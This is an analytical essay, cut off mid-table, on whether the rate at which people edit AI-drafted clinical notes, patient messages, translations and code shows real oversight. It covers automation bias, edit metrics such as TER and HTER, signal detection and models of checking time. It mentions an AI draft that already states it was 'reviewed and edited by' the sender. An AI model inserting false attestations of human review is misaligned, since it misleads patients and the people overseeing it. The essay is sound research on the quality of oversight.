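# Using human edit rates on AI drafts as a measure of oversight quality

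## Why would editing show that someone is overseeing an AI system?

An edit rate measures how much people change text or code that an AI system has written for them to check. Hospitals, translation agencies and software companies can all calculate one, because the program that presents the draft can save both the draft and the version the person finally used. A more ambitious use is to treat the rate as a sign that a person is really overseeing the system and catching its mistakes.

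Suppose an AI system drafts replies to a clinician's patient messages, and the clinician sends 50 of them in a day after changing three. There are several possible explanations, and each could be true for part of the day. The drafts may have been good, and the clinician may have read all 50 and agreed with 47. Most patients may have wanted only an appointment time or a repeat prescription, so the two-sentence replies left little to change. Or the clinician may have only glanced at the opening lines and changed whatever stood out.

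A manager who sees only "3 of 50" will probably interpret it in the way that suits their job. Someone deciding whether to renew the software contract takes it as a sign that the drafts are good, and someone planning staff hours takes it as time saved. Someone responsible for patient safety ought to be uneasy, or at least ask for more information.

### Oversight, workload and the quality of the drafts

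Here, a draft is text or code that an AI system produces for a person to check before anyone uses it. That person, the reviewer, may accept, change or reject it. "Edit rate" means any measure of how much reviewers change drafts. It can be the share of drafts with any change (6% in the clinician's case) or the amount of text changed within each draft, for which there are several formulas.

Oversight quality is how reliably review finds and repairs the errors that matter. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use a broader standard, judging human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Under either definition, quality depends on what happens to the errors, not on how much the reviewer types. Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into monitoring and intervening, which helps explain why edits are only a partial record of it. They treat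 monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and acts once the evidence is strong enough. An edit is an intervention, so an overseer who checks the text, finds nothing wrong and moves on has monitored it without leaving an edit.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) traces the idea to aviation research. Some of the clearest evidence for it in medicine comes from an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.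 Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated and were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold in an ordinary clinic, but the readers plainly had the skill to do better.

Something similar may well happen with written drafts, although the mammogram experiment did not test this. In *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI-written clinical note is hard to check because it reads well and is usually about right. The clinician often checks it from memory after the patient has left, in an organisation that bought the software to save time. Omissions are especially hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong.

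Draft quality and workload can both change the edit rate while the reviewer's vigilance stays the same. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) reports that volunteers writing audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is on the screen, contributed 7% of the final text on average when they used drafts from one AI system and 33% when they used drafts from a baseline system. Their contribution also rose with the time they took to finish (a correlation of 0.71). The volunteers with the lower percentage probably had better drafts, but better drafts might also have made them less vigilant, and the percentages can't show whether this happened.

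A low edit rate is not a safe sign of light work either, because some of the effort may have moved from typing to reading. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a hospital where clinicians who built on the AI draft spent less time writing but longer reading before they acted, and their total time in the inbox was about the same.

### Why organisations count edits

Reading a draft leaves little evidence that it happened. An organisation could ask its reviewers to declare that they had read each draft, but such a declaration can appear before any review has taken place. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reprints an AI system's draft reply to a patient with knee and elbow pain, which already ends with a statement that the message "was reviewed and edited by" the sender.

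Preston and colleagues make the same point about responsibility in general, arguing that a clinician can be formally responsible for a note without being able to find what is wrong with it. Sánchez adds that an organisation can meet a "human in the loop" requirement by having someone sign off on a recommendation without reading it.

Testing reviewers directly would give better evidence than edit rates, but it is expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a possible test in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect the bad outputs, intervene when they should and override the outputs correctly. Running such a test takes expertise. The results may not transfer to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test after the software or the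 staff change.

Software routinely records what people do, so an analyst can study thousands of messages without interrupting anyone. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used the audit logs of a health-record system to follow 75 professionals in New York for about ten months, and found that they used 19.4% of the AI drafts.

The University of California, Davis went beyond studying use to monitoring vigilance. In a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 physicians tried an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The vendor calculated how much of each draft the physicians changed. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median was 9.0% of the words and that 14.9% of notes had no edits. Averages for individual physicians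 ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Technical problems left this automatic record incomplete, with note-level figures for only 960 of the 7,545 notes.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that health systems track the share of notes that physicians edit heavily and the share they do not edit, to notice changes in vigilance early. They also treat the percentage edited as a secondary indicator of note quality. One number seems unable to serve both purposes on its own. If the unedited share doubled, the hospital could not tell from the vendor's figure alone whether the notes had improved or the physicians had stopped reading them.

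### From translation bills to patient messages

People were correcting machine output long before AI scribes existed. Translators use the term post-editing for correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. *Is machine translation post-editing worth the effort?* (Koponen, 2016) traces the practice to a 1958 plan at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, for putting Russian scientific papers into English. The plan called for editors who had good English and knew the technical vocabulary, but they did not need to know Russian. They would have had grammatical notes on each word, but no direct way to check the English against the original. The plan is an early example of how people can edit a lot with limited oversight of meaning.

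A 1966 report commissioned by the American government found that post-editing was not worth the trouble, and some of the funding ended. Post-editing continued from the 1970s at organizations such as the European Union's institutions and the Pan-American Health Organization, and grew as machine translation improved. The industry wanted to measure editing so that it could estimate effort, price jobs and decide whether to use machine translation at all. More editing meant a worse machine translation and a more expensive job, so less editing was better. Koponen warns that the number of changes can be a poor guide even to effort.

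Programming assistants suggest code as a programmer types, and counting how often the programmer accepts a suggestion gives a cruder measure. Later changes to accepted code are harder to track because people and AI systems may both have written parts of the same work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI companies have automated their own research, notes that organisations may have to build systems to record which parts an AI system wrote.

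Studies of AI-drafted messages and notes later adopted measures like those used in translation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients from 2023 to 2025. Common measures in these studies were message length and edit distance (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final version). Much of this work still uses edits to measure labour. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, for example, counts 18,140 words added to 248 notes and 2,274 deleted, and reports them alongside estimates of typing and reading time. The proposal from Davis uses the same kind of number to draw conclusions about the person doing the editing, a much larger inference than translation agencies needed to make.

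### What a correction proves

Edits can be strong evidence of oversight. Suppose a draft tells a patient to take 50 milligrams of a drug, and the reply that goes out gives the correct dose, 5 milligrams. Somebody read that line, knew or looked up the right dose, and had the authority to change it. A training certificate or a signature establishes none of this. Such corrections are not rare, either. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Removing errors from a text means changing it, so successful oversight of faulty drafts must involve some editing.

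A lack of edits can also show bad oversight if someone knows how often the drafts are wrong. The physicians at Davis assessed 356 of their AI-drafted notes and found that 19, or 5.3%, contained an error that risked serious harm if nobody corrected it. At that rate, a physician who signed 300 notes without changing a word would, on average, let about 16 such errors into patients' records.

A careful reader of a correct draft changes nothing, and so looks the same in the log as a colleague who never opened the message properly. Sánchez raises the same difficulty about how often clinicians override an AI system's recommendations. An override rate near zero may come from uncritical acceptance, but also from an accurate system, easy cases, or a workflow that gives clinicians no opportunity to disagree. A high rate doesn't guarantee that clinicians are vigilant either, since those who are tired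 of constant alerts may dismiss them by habit.

People also edit drafts that contain no error. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians correct mistakes and restore missing details, but also rewrite passages to suit the conventions of their specialty, under pressure from billing rules and possible legal scrutiny. The Davis figures suggest that edits to error-free notes may be common. Physicians there had no quality concerns about 68% of the notes they assessed, yet they edited about 85% of the notes for which the vendor supplied data. The comparison is rough because the two samples differ, but if they were alike, at least half of all notes would have been both free of concerns and edited, and most of the edited notes would have contained none of the problems the physicians' survey asked about. A similarity score for the whole note does not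 help distinguish these edits from corrections because, as *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* points out, such scores do not show what content changed.

So the clinician with 50 replies has left some evidence of reading the three they edited, and almost none about whether they read the other 47. Even in those three, the edits are evidence only about the lines that changed, since someone who softens the greeting may not have read as far as the dose.

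## How is editing measured, and does it track effort?

Suppose one of the clinician's 50 drafts is a 120-word reply that tells a patient starting methotrexate for arthritis to take the tablets daily. People with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. The clinician changes "daily" to "weekly". Another 120-word draft contains no errors, but the clinician finds it stiff and replaces the 24 words of greeting and closing with 24 warmer ones. The dosing correction changes 0.8% of the words, and the new greeting and closing change 20%.

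### Measures of changed text

The simplest measure is the edited share, the fraction of drafts that reviewers change at all. Each of these replies counts as one edited draft, as would a reply in which the clinician had only deleted a comma. Programming tools often record whether the programmer accepted a suggestion, which is just as coarse.

Edit distance measures the size of a change. The usual version, Levenshtein distance, counts single-character edits. Turning "daily" into "weekly" takes four edits, three to replace "dai" with "wee" and one to add the "k". Long texts leave room for more edits than short ones, so analysts usually divide by length. At the translation agency that Terribile (2023) studied in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, the software reports, roughly, the number of edited characters as a percentage of the characters in the reference, the text it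 compares the draft with.

Word error rate applies the same idea to whole words. It comes from speech recognition, where researchers compare a machine's transcript with a correct one:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words in the reference

An AI draft usually has no independent correct version, so analysts use the reviewer's final text as the reference. The dosing correction then scores 1 ÷ 120, or 0.8%. But the name "error rate" is accurate only if the reviewer is always right. An error the reviewer leaves in counts as a match, and a needless or mistaken change counts as an error in the draft.

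The choice of denominator can greatly change the measured edit rate. If a reviewer cuts a 120-word draft to 40 words, dividing the 80 deletions by the length of the final text gives a word error rate of 200%, while dividing by the length of the draft gives 67%. Two hospitals that use different denominators can't compare their figures.

Moving text also inflates word error rate. If the clinician moves a 12-word sentence about when to call the surgery from the end of a reply to the top, word error rate counts 12 deletions and 12 insertions. In *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) define translation edit rate (TER), which adds a fourth kind of edit, the shift. Moving any unbroken run of words any distance counts as one edit, though Snover and colleagues admit that this value is somewhat arbitrary.

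Another weakness of comparing texts is that it counts differences that don't change the meaning, as their worked example shows. A machine translation had "the Saudis" where the reference had "Saudi Arabia", put "this week" in a different place and left out the word "American". TER counts two substitutions, one shift and one insertion, which is four edits against a 13-word reference, or 31%. Yet the machine translation was fluent and, apart from the missing word, meant the same thing.

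HTER, or human-targeted translation edit rate, reduces this problem by comparing the machine translation with a version that a person has edited until it is fluent and has the right meaning. When Snover and colleagues tried this on 100 sentences translated from Arabic by two systems, the average rate was 33.5%, against 49.6% when they used four independently written translations as references. About a third of the edits counted with the independent translations had come from comparing the output with other people's wording.

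Those editors were coached to keep their edits few, and the researchers warn that scores are much higher without coaching. Clinicians have no reason to minimise their edits, so an HTER calculated from their replies will count changes of taste, such as the warmer greeting, as well as corrections.

Some analysts prefer to report the percentage of the draft's words retained in the final version. This measure is easy to understand but ignores additions. If the draft omits a dangerous side effect and the clinician adds a 30-word warning but changes nothing else, the figure is still 100%.

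The table applies the measures to four edits of a 120-word draft. It uses the final text as the reference, assumes that new wording shares no words with the old, and ignores word order when counting retained words.

| Measure | "Daily" changed to "weekly" | 24 words of greeting and closing replaced | 12-word sentence moved to the top | 30-word warning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited share | counts as edited | counts as edited | counts as edited | counts as edited |
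| Edit distance in words | 1 | 24 | 24 | 30 |
| Word error rate | 0.8% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| HTER | 0.8% | 20% | 0.8% | 20% |
| Words retained | 99.2% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Adding a new greeting and adding a missing safety warning produce the same word error rate, about 24 times that of the dosing correction. The dosing correction has the same HTER as moving a sentence. If the draft had correctly said "weekly" and the clinician had changed it to "daily", every figure in the dosing column would be the same.

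### Time, keystrokes and thought

Most of the research on these measures is about whether they are a good guide to effort. It usually starts from three kinds of post-editing effort that the translation researcher Hans Krings distinguished in 2001. As Koponen (2012) explains in *Comparing human perceptions of post-editing effort with post-editing operations*, temporal effort is the time the work takes, technical effort is the typing, cutting and pasting, and cognitive effort is the thought that goes into finding errors and planning corrections. Krings regarded temporal effort as the result of the other two, with cognitive effort as the decisive part.

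The three can easily differ. Replacing "daily" takes about a dozen keystrokes, but the clinician may have opened the patient's record and checked the dose first. Replacing the greeting takes far more typing but hardly any thought.

Comparing the draft with the final text gives at best an incomplete estimate of how much typing the editor did. In *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact on Post-editing Effort*, Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues (2017) point out that a translator may return to a phrase several times and change it each time. HTER counts only the difference between the machine's wording and the final version, so a phrase that is changed and then restored to the machine's wording adds nothing to the score.

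Measures of editing also leave out the time spent reading. For *Time Is Effort*, a study of grammar-correction software, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) timed eight professional editors on more than 17,000 sentence corrections. They found that deciding whether a sentence needed correcting noticeably affected the time taken.

Even time records can omit the time people spend looking things up. The software at Terribile's translation agency removes any period of more than two minutes without activity so that breaks do not count as work, but this also removes longer stretches that translators spend on research or reading the client's instructions. A hospital that measured reviewing time the same way could miss the minutes a clinician spent checking a dose in another program.

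Eye-tracking is a better measure of reading. Moorkens's *Eye-Tracking as a Measure of Cognitive Effort for Post-Editing of Machine Translation* describes an experiment in which translation students edited Portuguese translations of Wikipedia articles. For part of the work, coloured labels told them how much editing each sentence was likely to need. On average the labels made no real difference to effort, but some students did not look at the English original at all when the label was green. Those students could still have polished the Portuguese, and an edit count would have included their changes without showing that they had never compared the translation with the original.

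### How closely edit counts follow effort

Researchers usually report the relationship between editing and effort as a correlation, where 1 means the two rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Character edit distance is a very good measure of typing. In *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, Devatine and Abraham (2024) reanalysed the work of five professional translators who each edited about a thousand machine-translated passages. Edit distance had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.91 with keystrokes, depending on the translator, and 0.55 to 0.73 with time. The correlation between TER and time was only 0.26 to 0.38.

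The result was similar when four accounting experts corrected 200 answers written by an AI system. Editing time had a correlation of 0.68 with edit distance and 0.42 with TER. The experts had reference material beside them and often seem to have copied from it. Pasting a paragraph takes a second or two but adds hundreds of characters to the edit distance. A measure that Devatine and Abraham designed to give copied passages little weight had a correlation of 0.81 with editing time.

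Other attempts to improve on raw counts have helped less. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave extra weight to factual corrections and changes of meaning, on the theory that they take more thought than surface changes. This raised the correlation with editing time from 0.59 to 0.69. Vadehra and colleagues predicted editing time from the number and types of edits and the length of the sentence. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.57 with the real times and were off by 16 to 19 seconds on average, for sentences that took roughly half a minute each.

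These moderate relationships may be good enough for some purposes. *Estimating post-editing effort* (Scarton, Forcada and colleagues, 2019) found that HTER and similar measures were better guides to editing time per word than people's direct ratings of translation quality. A company choosing between two translation systems could reasonably prefer edit counts to quality ratings.

Evidence from commercial work is less encouraging. Terribile examined almost 24 million post-edited words from the agency's ordinary work between 2019 and 2021, and concluded that edit distance did not correlate strongly enough with speed to stand in for productivity. Four earlier, much smaller studies had found correlations ranging from weak to strong. Speeds in commercial work also depend on the translator, the text and how accurately the software measures time, which would explain some of the difference from the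 laboratory results. But these are the conditions under which some agencies use edit distance to set translators' pay.

The link is weak partly because an edit rate is a percentage, so it doesn't reflect how much text the reviewer had to read. *Relations between different types of post-editing operations, cognitive effort and temporal effort* (Popović, Lommel and colleagues, 2014) compared sentences that took a long time to edit with sentences that were quick to edit. Among translations of similar quality, the two groups had nearly the same edit rates, but the slow sentences were longer. In the better French-to-English translations, the slow sentences averaged 43 words and the quick ones 23.

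Length also matters in Koponen's study, which looked for sentences where the amount of editing did not match the effort people expected. Three professional translators had rated how much editing English-to-Spanish machine translations would need. Koponen picked out 37 sentences that the raters thought needed changes to at least half of the text, although the TER was 0.33 or lower. These sentences averaged 40 words, about twice the length of sentences with similar TER that the raters thought easy, and more of their words had to move. Another 35 sentences had a TER of at least 0.45, although the raters expected them to need little editing. These averaged 16 words, and more of their edits only corrected the form of a word.

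Koponen takes the ratings as a sign of cognitive effort, since a rater has to find the problems before judging how much work they will cause. The ratings are also predictions, so some of the mismatch between ratings and edits may come from raters predicting poorly. Still, it seems plausible that a long sentence with one tangled phrase is hard to check but quick to retype, while a short one with four wrong word endings is easy to check but slower to correct.

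Daems and colleagues recorded effort during editing, using software that logged keystrokes and a camera that tracked eye movements. Thirteen professional translators and ten students edited Dutch machine translations of English news articles, producing data on 721 edited sentences. HTER, editing time and the number of times the eyes stopped on a word all rose when the translation contained more serious errors, so to that extent edit counts and effort rose together.

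The results looked different when the researchers separated the errors by type. Spelling mistakes, grammatical disagreement and some changes of meaning affected HTER, but the first two did not help to predict any other measure of effort. Problems of coherence, such as a sentence that made no logical sense, affected time the most. The study used only eight short articles, so the exact list of error types might differ in another sample. But the basic result fits the dosing example, because errors that are easy to see can produce many edits, while an error of logic slows the reader down and may need only a word or two to repair.

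In Moorkens' experiment, editing time correlated more strongly with the number of eye fixations than with HTER. Among four experienced members of staff, the correlation with time was 0.94 for fixations and 0.52 for HTER. Among ten students, it was 0.67 for fixations and 0.11 for HTER, which is close to no relationship. These groups are tiny, and time and fixations are bound to be related because a longer look allows more fixations.

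Editing software can also affect how much text a person changes in a given time. In a laboratory study for *Papers-to-Posts* (2024), people revised AI-drafted blog posts about research papers. The average edit distance was 3,977 characters with the tool being tested and 2,764 with a baseline tool, and the difference did not seem to come from spending more time. A hospital that introduced a better editing tool could therefore see its edit rates rise even if its clinicians worked no harder.

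### When the drafts get better

The audio-description study found some of the strongest correlations between editing and time, but also cases where they weaken. Its 30 volunteers produced 112 edited drafts. The researchers calculated human contribution from changes to each description's wording, its timing, and whether the video paused for it. This measure had a correlation of 0.71 with completion time, only slightly better than the 0.68 for edit distance alone.

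Both figures combine drafts from two systems. Drafts from the baseline system took about 31 minutes to edit and those from the better system about 14, so part of the overall correlation probably reflects the difference between the systems. Within the better system's drafts, the correlation fell to 0.59 for rankings and 0.40 for the values themselves. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. By this measure, human contribution accounted for about half of the variation in editing time across all the drafts, but only 16% within the better system's drafts.

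*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* attributes the drop mainly to the narrow range of the scores, since nobody changed the better drafts much. This is a reasonable statistical explanation, but it does not help a manager whose reviewers all have good drafts. If most reviewers change between 2% and 10% of the text, the manager can learn little about how long each one worked by comparing their edit rates.

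Large contributions could also be fairly mechanical. Of the 664 descriptions that volunteers deleted from the baseline drafts, 423 came from a single neuroscience video, where the draft was full of repetition and the narrator talked almost continuously. Deleting them took many edits but probably little judgement about each one.

### Workload and errors caught

Edit distance measures typing well and, over many drafts, gives a rough estimate of time spent editing, but it is a poor guide to how much thought went into any particular edit. An organisation could use it to estimate how much rewriting a new system causes, ideally alongside records of reading time and draft length.

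Even a better measure of effort would not show how many errors editors caught. One of the better audio-description drafts, for an origami video, had the instruction to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed a turn of 90. Only one of the 13 volunteers who edited that draft corrected the number. The other 12 may have worked hard on the rest of the description, and all their edits and minutes would still count as effort.

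Even careful editing leaves errors behind. In the original HTER experiment, other annotators checked the edited translations and changed another 0.63 words per sentence on average. Most of these changes fixed small slips, such as a wrong tense. The corrections raised the average HTER, so the errors the first editors missed had made the machine translations look better than they were.

Editing can also introduce errors. A few of the edited translations that Koponen examined lacked words or whole clauses from the English original, and it was not always clear whether the editor had meant to leave them out. TER counts the accidental loss of a clause in the same way as the deliberate removal of a mistake.

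## Why can careful and careless reviewers have the same edit rate?

An edit log includes both changes to drafts with errors and changes to drafts that were fine. Three numbers describe this mix. The draft error rate, q, is the fraction of drafts with an error that matters. The catch rate, s, is the fraction of those drafts in which the reviewer fixes the error. The needless edit rate, f, is the fraction of the other drafts that the reviewer changes anyway. Making a greeting warmer counts as a needless edit here, even if it improves the draft, because it doesn't fix an error that matters.

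Repairs make up q·s of all drafts, and needless edits make up (1 − q)·f. The edited share, e, is the sum of the two:

e = q·s + (1 − q)·f

An escaped error is one that remains after review, and the share of drafts containing one is q·(1 − s). Anyone responsible for safety wants to know this share, but the software records e instead.

Reviewers can also change a faulty draft and leave the error in place. If this happens in a fraction u of the faulty drafts, it adds q·u to the edited share. Reviewers may even notice an error and still fail to fix it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In 71 of the tasks, the agent's code had a planted defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants resolved 28 of these defects and recognised four others but failed to resolve them. The examples below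 leave out the q·u term, which makes edits look like slightly better evidence than they are.

### One equation with three unknowns

Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 drafts, of which 100 contain an error. The first fixes 90 of these and changes 9 of the 900 error-free drafts. The second fixes only 30 but rewords 69 of the error-free drafts. Each edits 99 drafts, or 9.9%, but the first lets 10 errors through and the second lets 70 through.

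Changes over time are just as ambiguous. If the first reviewer's edited share drops to about 3%, the software may have improved, so that only 2% of drafts now contain an error. The reviewer is then as careful as before, and 0.2% of drafts go out with an error. But if drafts contain errors as often as before and the reviewer now catches only 20% of them, 8% of drafts go out with an error. The second case has 40 times as many missed errors, but the edited shares differ by only about 0.1 percentage points.

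| Reviewer | Draft error rate (q) | Catch rate (s) | Needless edit rate (f) | Edited share (e) | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | 90% | 1% | 9.9% | 1% |
| Careless | 10% | 30% | 7.7% | 9.9% | 7% |
| Careful, with better drafts | 2% | 90% | 1% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| No longer careful, with the same drafts | 10% | 20% | 1% | 2.9% | 8% |

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. An edit corresponds to a positive test result, and an error in the draft to the disease. Lewis and Torgerson (2012) give the same equation in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* and point out that it has three unknowns, but the data provide only one piece of information.

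Someone who knew s and f could solve for the draft error rate:

q = (e − f) ÷ (s − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that estimates of the two rates must hold in the population under study. In the last row of the table, for example, the edited share falls to 2.9%. A manager who assumed that the reviewer still had a catch rate of 90% and a needless edit rate of 1% would calculate that 2.1% of drafts contained errors, when the true figure is 10%. The formula cannot be used when s equals f, because someone who edits faulty and sound drafts equally often will have the same edited share regardless of how many drafts contain errors.

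As drafts improve, a larger share of edits is also likely to be needless. In one of Lewis and Torgerson's examples, about 1% of a cattle herd has tuberculosis. A blood test detects 91% of infected animals and wrongly flags 3.5% of healthy ones, so about 80% of its positive results are false alarms. If 1% of drafts were faulty, a reviewer with the same two rates would make about four needless edits for every repair. When errors are that rare, the edit rate depends mostly on the reviewer's tendency to reword drafts that don't need it.

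### What an edit rate can prove

An edit rate can still prove something when there is an independent estimate of q, such as one from an audit of the drafts. Every repair is an edit, so q·s can't be larger than e. The escaped errors are whatever remains of q after the repairs, which gives a lower bound:

share of drafts with an escaped error ≥ q − e

If an audit finds errors in 10% of drafts and reviewers edit only 4%, at least 6% of drafts went out with errors. Reviewers caught at most 40% of the faulty drafts, and fewer if any edit didn't fix an error. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that, in the extreme case, an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing, regardless of the official procedure.

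The bound holds only if the organisation counts rejected drafts as edited, since a clinician who discards a bad draft and writes a new reply has removed the error. The audit also has to cover the same kind of drafts as the edit rate.

The bound applies only to long-run averages. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the clinician who changed three of 50 replies in a day would, on average, have received five faulty drafts and missed at least two. But there is about a one in four chance that a batch of 50 contains three or fewer faulty drafts, in which case the clinician may have caught them all. One day at this edit rate is therefore weak evidence of missed errors, while a few months at the same rate would be much stronger evidence.

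The bound is often uninformative. With the Davis figures, it equals an error rate of 5.3% minus an edited share of about 85%, which is negative and so rules nothing out.

A high edit rate does not guarantee that few errors remain. If 10% of drafts contain errors, a reviewer could edit only the other 90% and fix none of them. A reviewer could even edit every draft and leave every error in place, since an edit may change something other than the error. For this reason, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases.

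An experiment with physicians and final-year medical students comes close to this situation. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants, more than a third of them students, to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The AI's recommendation was wrong for all of the last ten recordings. Because there were only two possible answers, participants were right whenever they overrode the AI. They were right 58% of the time, so they overrode 58% of the recommendations. On a hospital's dashboard, that rate would look like very careful reviewing, even though participants still gave the wrong answer the other 42% of the time.

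### Discernment and readiness to edit

Careful and careless reviewers differ mainly in how well they can tell a faulty draft from a sound one. Reviewers can also differ in how much evidence they want before they change anything. Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues drew on to describe monitoring, separates these two qualities. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people who watch AI systems for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

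The theory uses a function z that turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 1.28 and 10% becomes about −1.28. With the formulas that Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give, and with repairs as the hits and needless edits as the false alarms, the two qualities are:

sensitivity (d′) = z(s) − z(f)

criterion = −½ × [z(s) + z(f)]

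Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a reviewer distinguishes drafts that need editing from those that don't, and the criterion measures how reluctant the reviewer is to edit. The careful reviewer has a d′ of 3.6 and the careless one has a d′ of 0.9, but both edit 9.9% of drafts. Someone who edited 9.9% of drafts at random would have a d′ of zero.

The careful reviewer could also let more errors through while still telling good drafts from bad as well as before, by making a change only when almost certain that something is wrong. If d′ is still 3.6 and the reviewer catches 30% of errors, they make almost no needless edits. They then edit 3% of drafts and let errors through in 7%. More training in spotting errors would be the wrong remedy for this person, who may just be worried about slowing the clinic down.

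The calculation needs both rates because a reviewer who rewrites nearly everything can have a high catch rate, and one who changes almost nothing can have a low needless edit rate. The formulas also count every edit as a judgement that the draft was wrong, but clinicians often change a greeting without thinking it was an error. Counting those changes as false alarms makes reviewers look less discerning than they are.

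Benk and Miller's own experiment shows that how well people detect something and how readily they report it can vary separately. They had 290 people judge whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no help, some received recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence with an AI tool that made no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present, with a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the unaided group's baseline of 1.16. Participants who knew more about the subject were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion. The task was a word puzzle with no drafts to correct, but the results make it plausible that a redesigned review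 screen could change how readily people edit without changing how well they spot errors.

Reluctance to edit isn't always a fault. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people taking advice from an AI system and finds that a general tendency to accept the advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system that wrote the draft may do more harm by changing it than by leaving it alone.

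Better drafts contain fewer errors, which may make reviewers more reluctant to edit. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. In other experiments, making targets rarer could raise the share of targets people missed from 10% to 30% or 40%, usually with fewer false alarms.

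If the same thing happened with drafts, s and f would both fall as q fell. Suppose q drops from 10% to 2% and the careful reviewer, with the same d′, starts to miss 35% of errors instead of 10%. The edited share falls to about 1.4%, and the reviewer misses errors in 0.7% of drafts. That is lower than the original 1%, but much higher than the 0.2% the hospital would expect if the reviewer still missed only 10% of errors.

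The shift may be smaller in a clinic. It was larger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and clinicians seldom get feedback like that. Caruso and colleagues also found signs that small studies exaggerate the shift. However, *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes a similar result with a simulated AI model that drew boxes around suspected targets. As the model became more accurate, participants became more likely to accept a box that contained the wrong item.

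### How long is it worth checking?

How many errors reviewers catch also depends on how long they look, and a sensible reviewer would spend less time on drafts that are rarely wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this choice. The most similar model is in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), where a worker chooses how often to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result.

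Lijo treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

s = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The formula comes from a 1946 US Navy report on searching for targets. With κ at 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in the first 5 minutes and 86% within 10, so each further minute finds less than the one before.

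Repairing an error takes R minutes, and an escaped error costs c minutes to sort out later. Finding an error therefore saves c − R minutes. After V minutes of checking, one more minute has a chance of roughly (q/κ)·exp(−V/κ) of turning up an error. The reviewer should stop when that chance, multiplied by the saving, has fallen to the one minute it costs. Solving for V gives

optimal checking time = κ·ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

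When the draft error rate q is below the threshold q†, checking is not worth any time. Above the threshold, substituting the optimal checking time into the detection formula gives a catch rate of 1 − q†/q. The share of drafts with an escaped error is then q × q†/q = q†, which does not depend on how good the drafts are.

Reviewers therefore repair a share q − q† of all drafts. This is also the share they edit, because the model has no needless edits. The table uses the values in Lijo's example, where κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error counts as a loss of 600 minutes. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%.

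| Draft error rate | Optimal checking time | Catch rate | Drafts repaired | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 9.15% | 0.85% |
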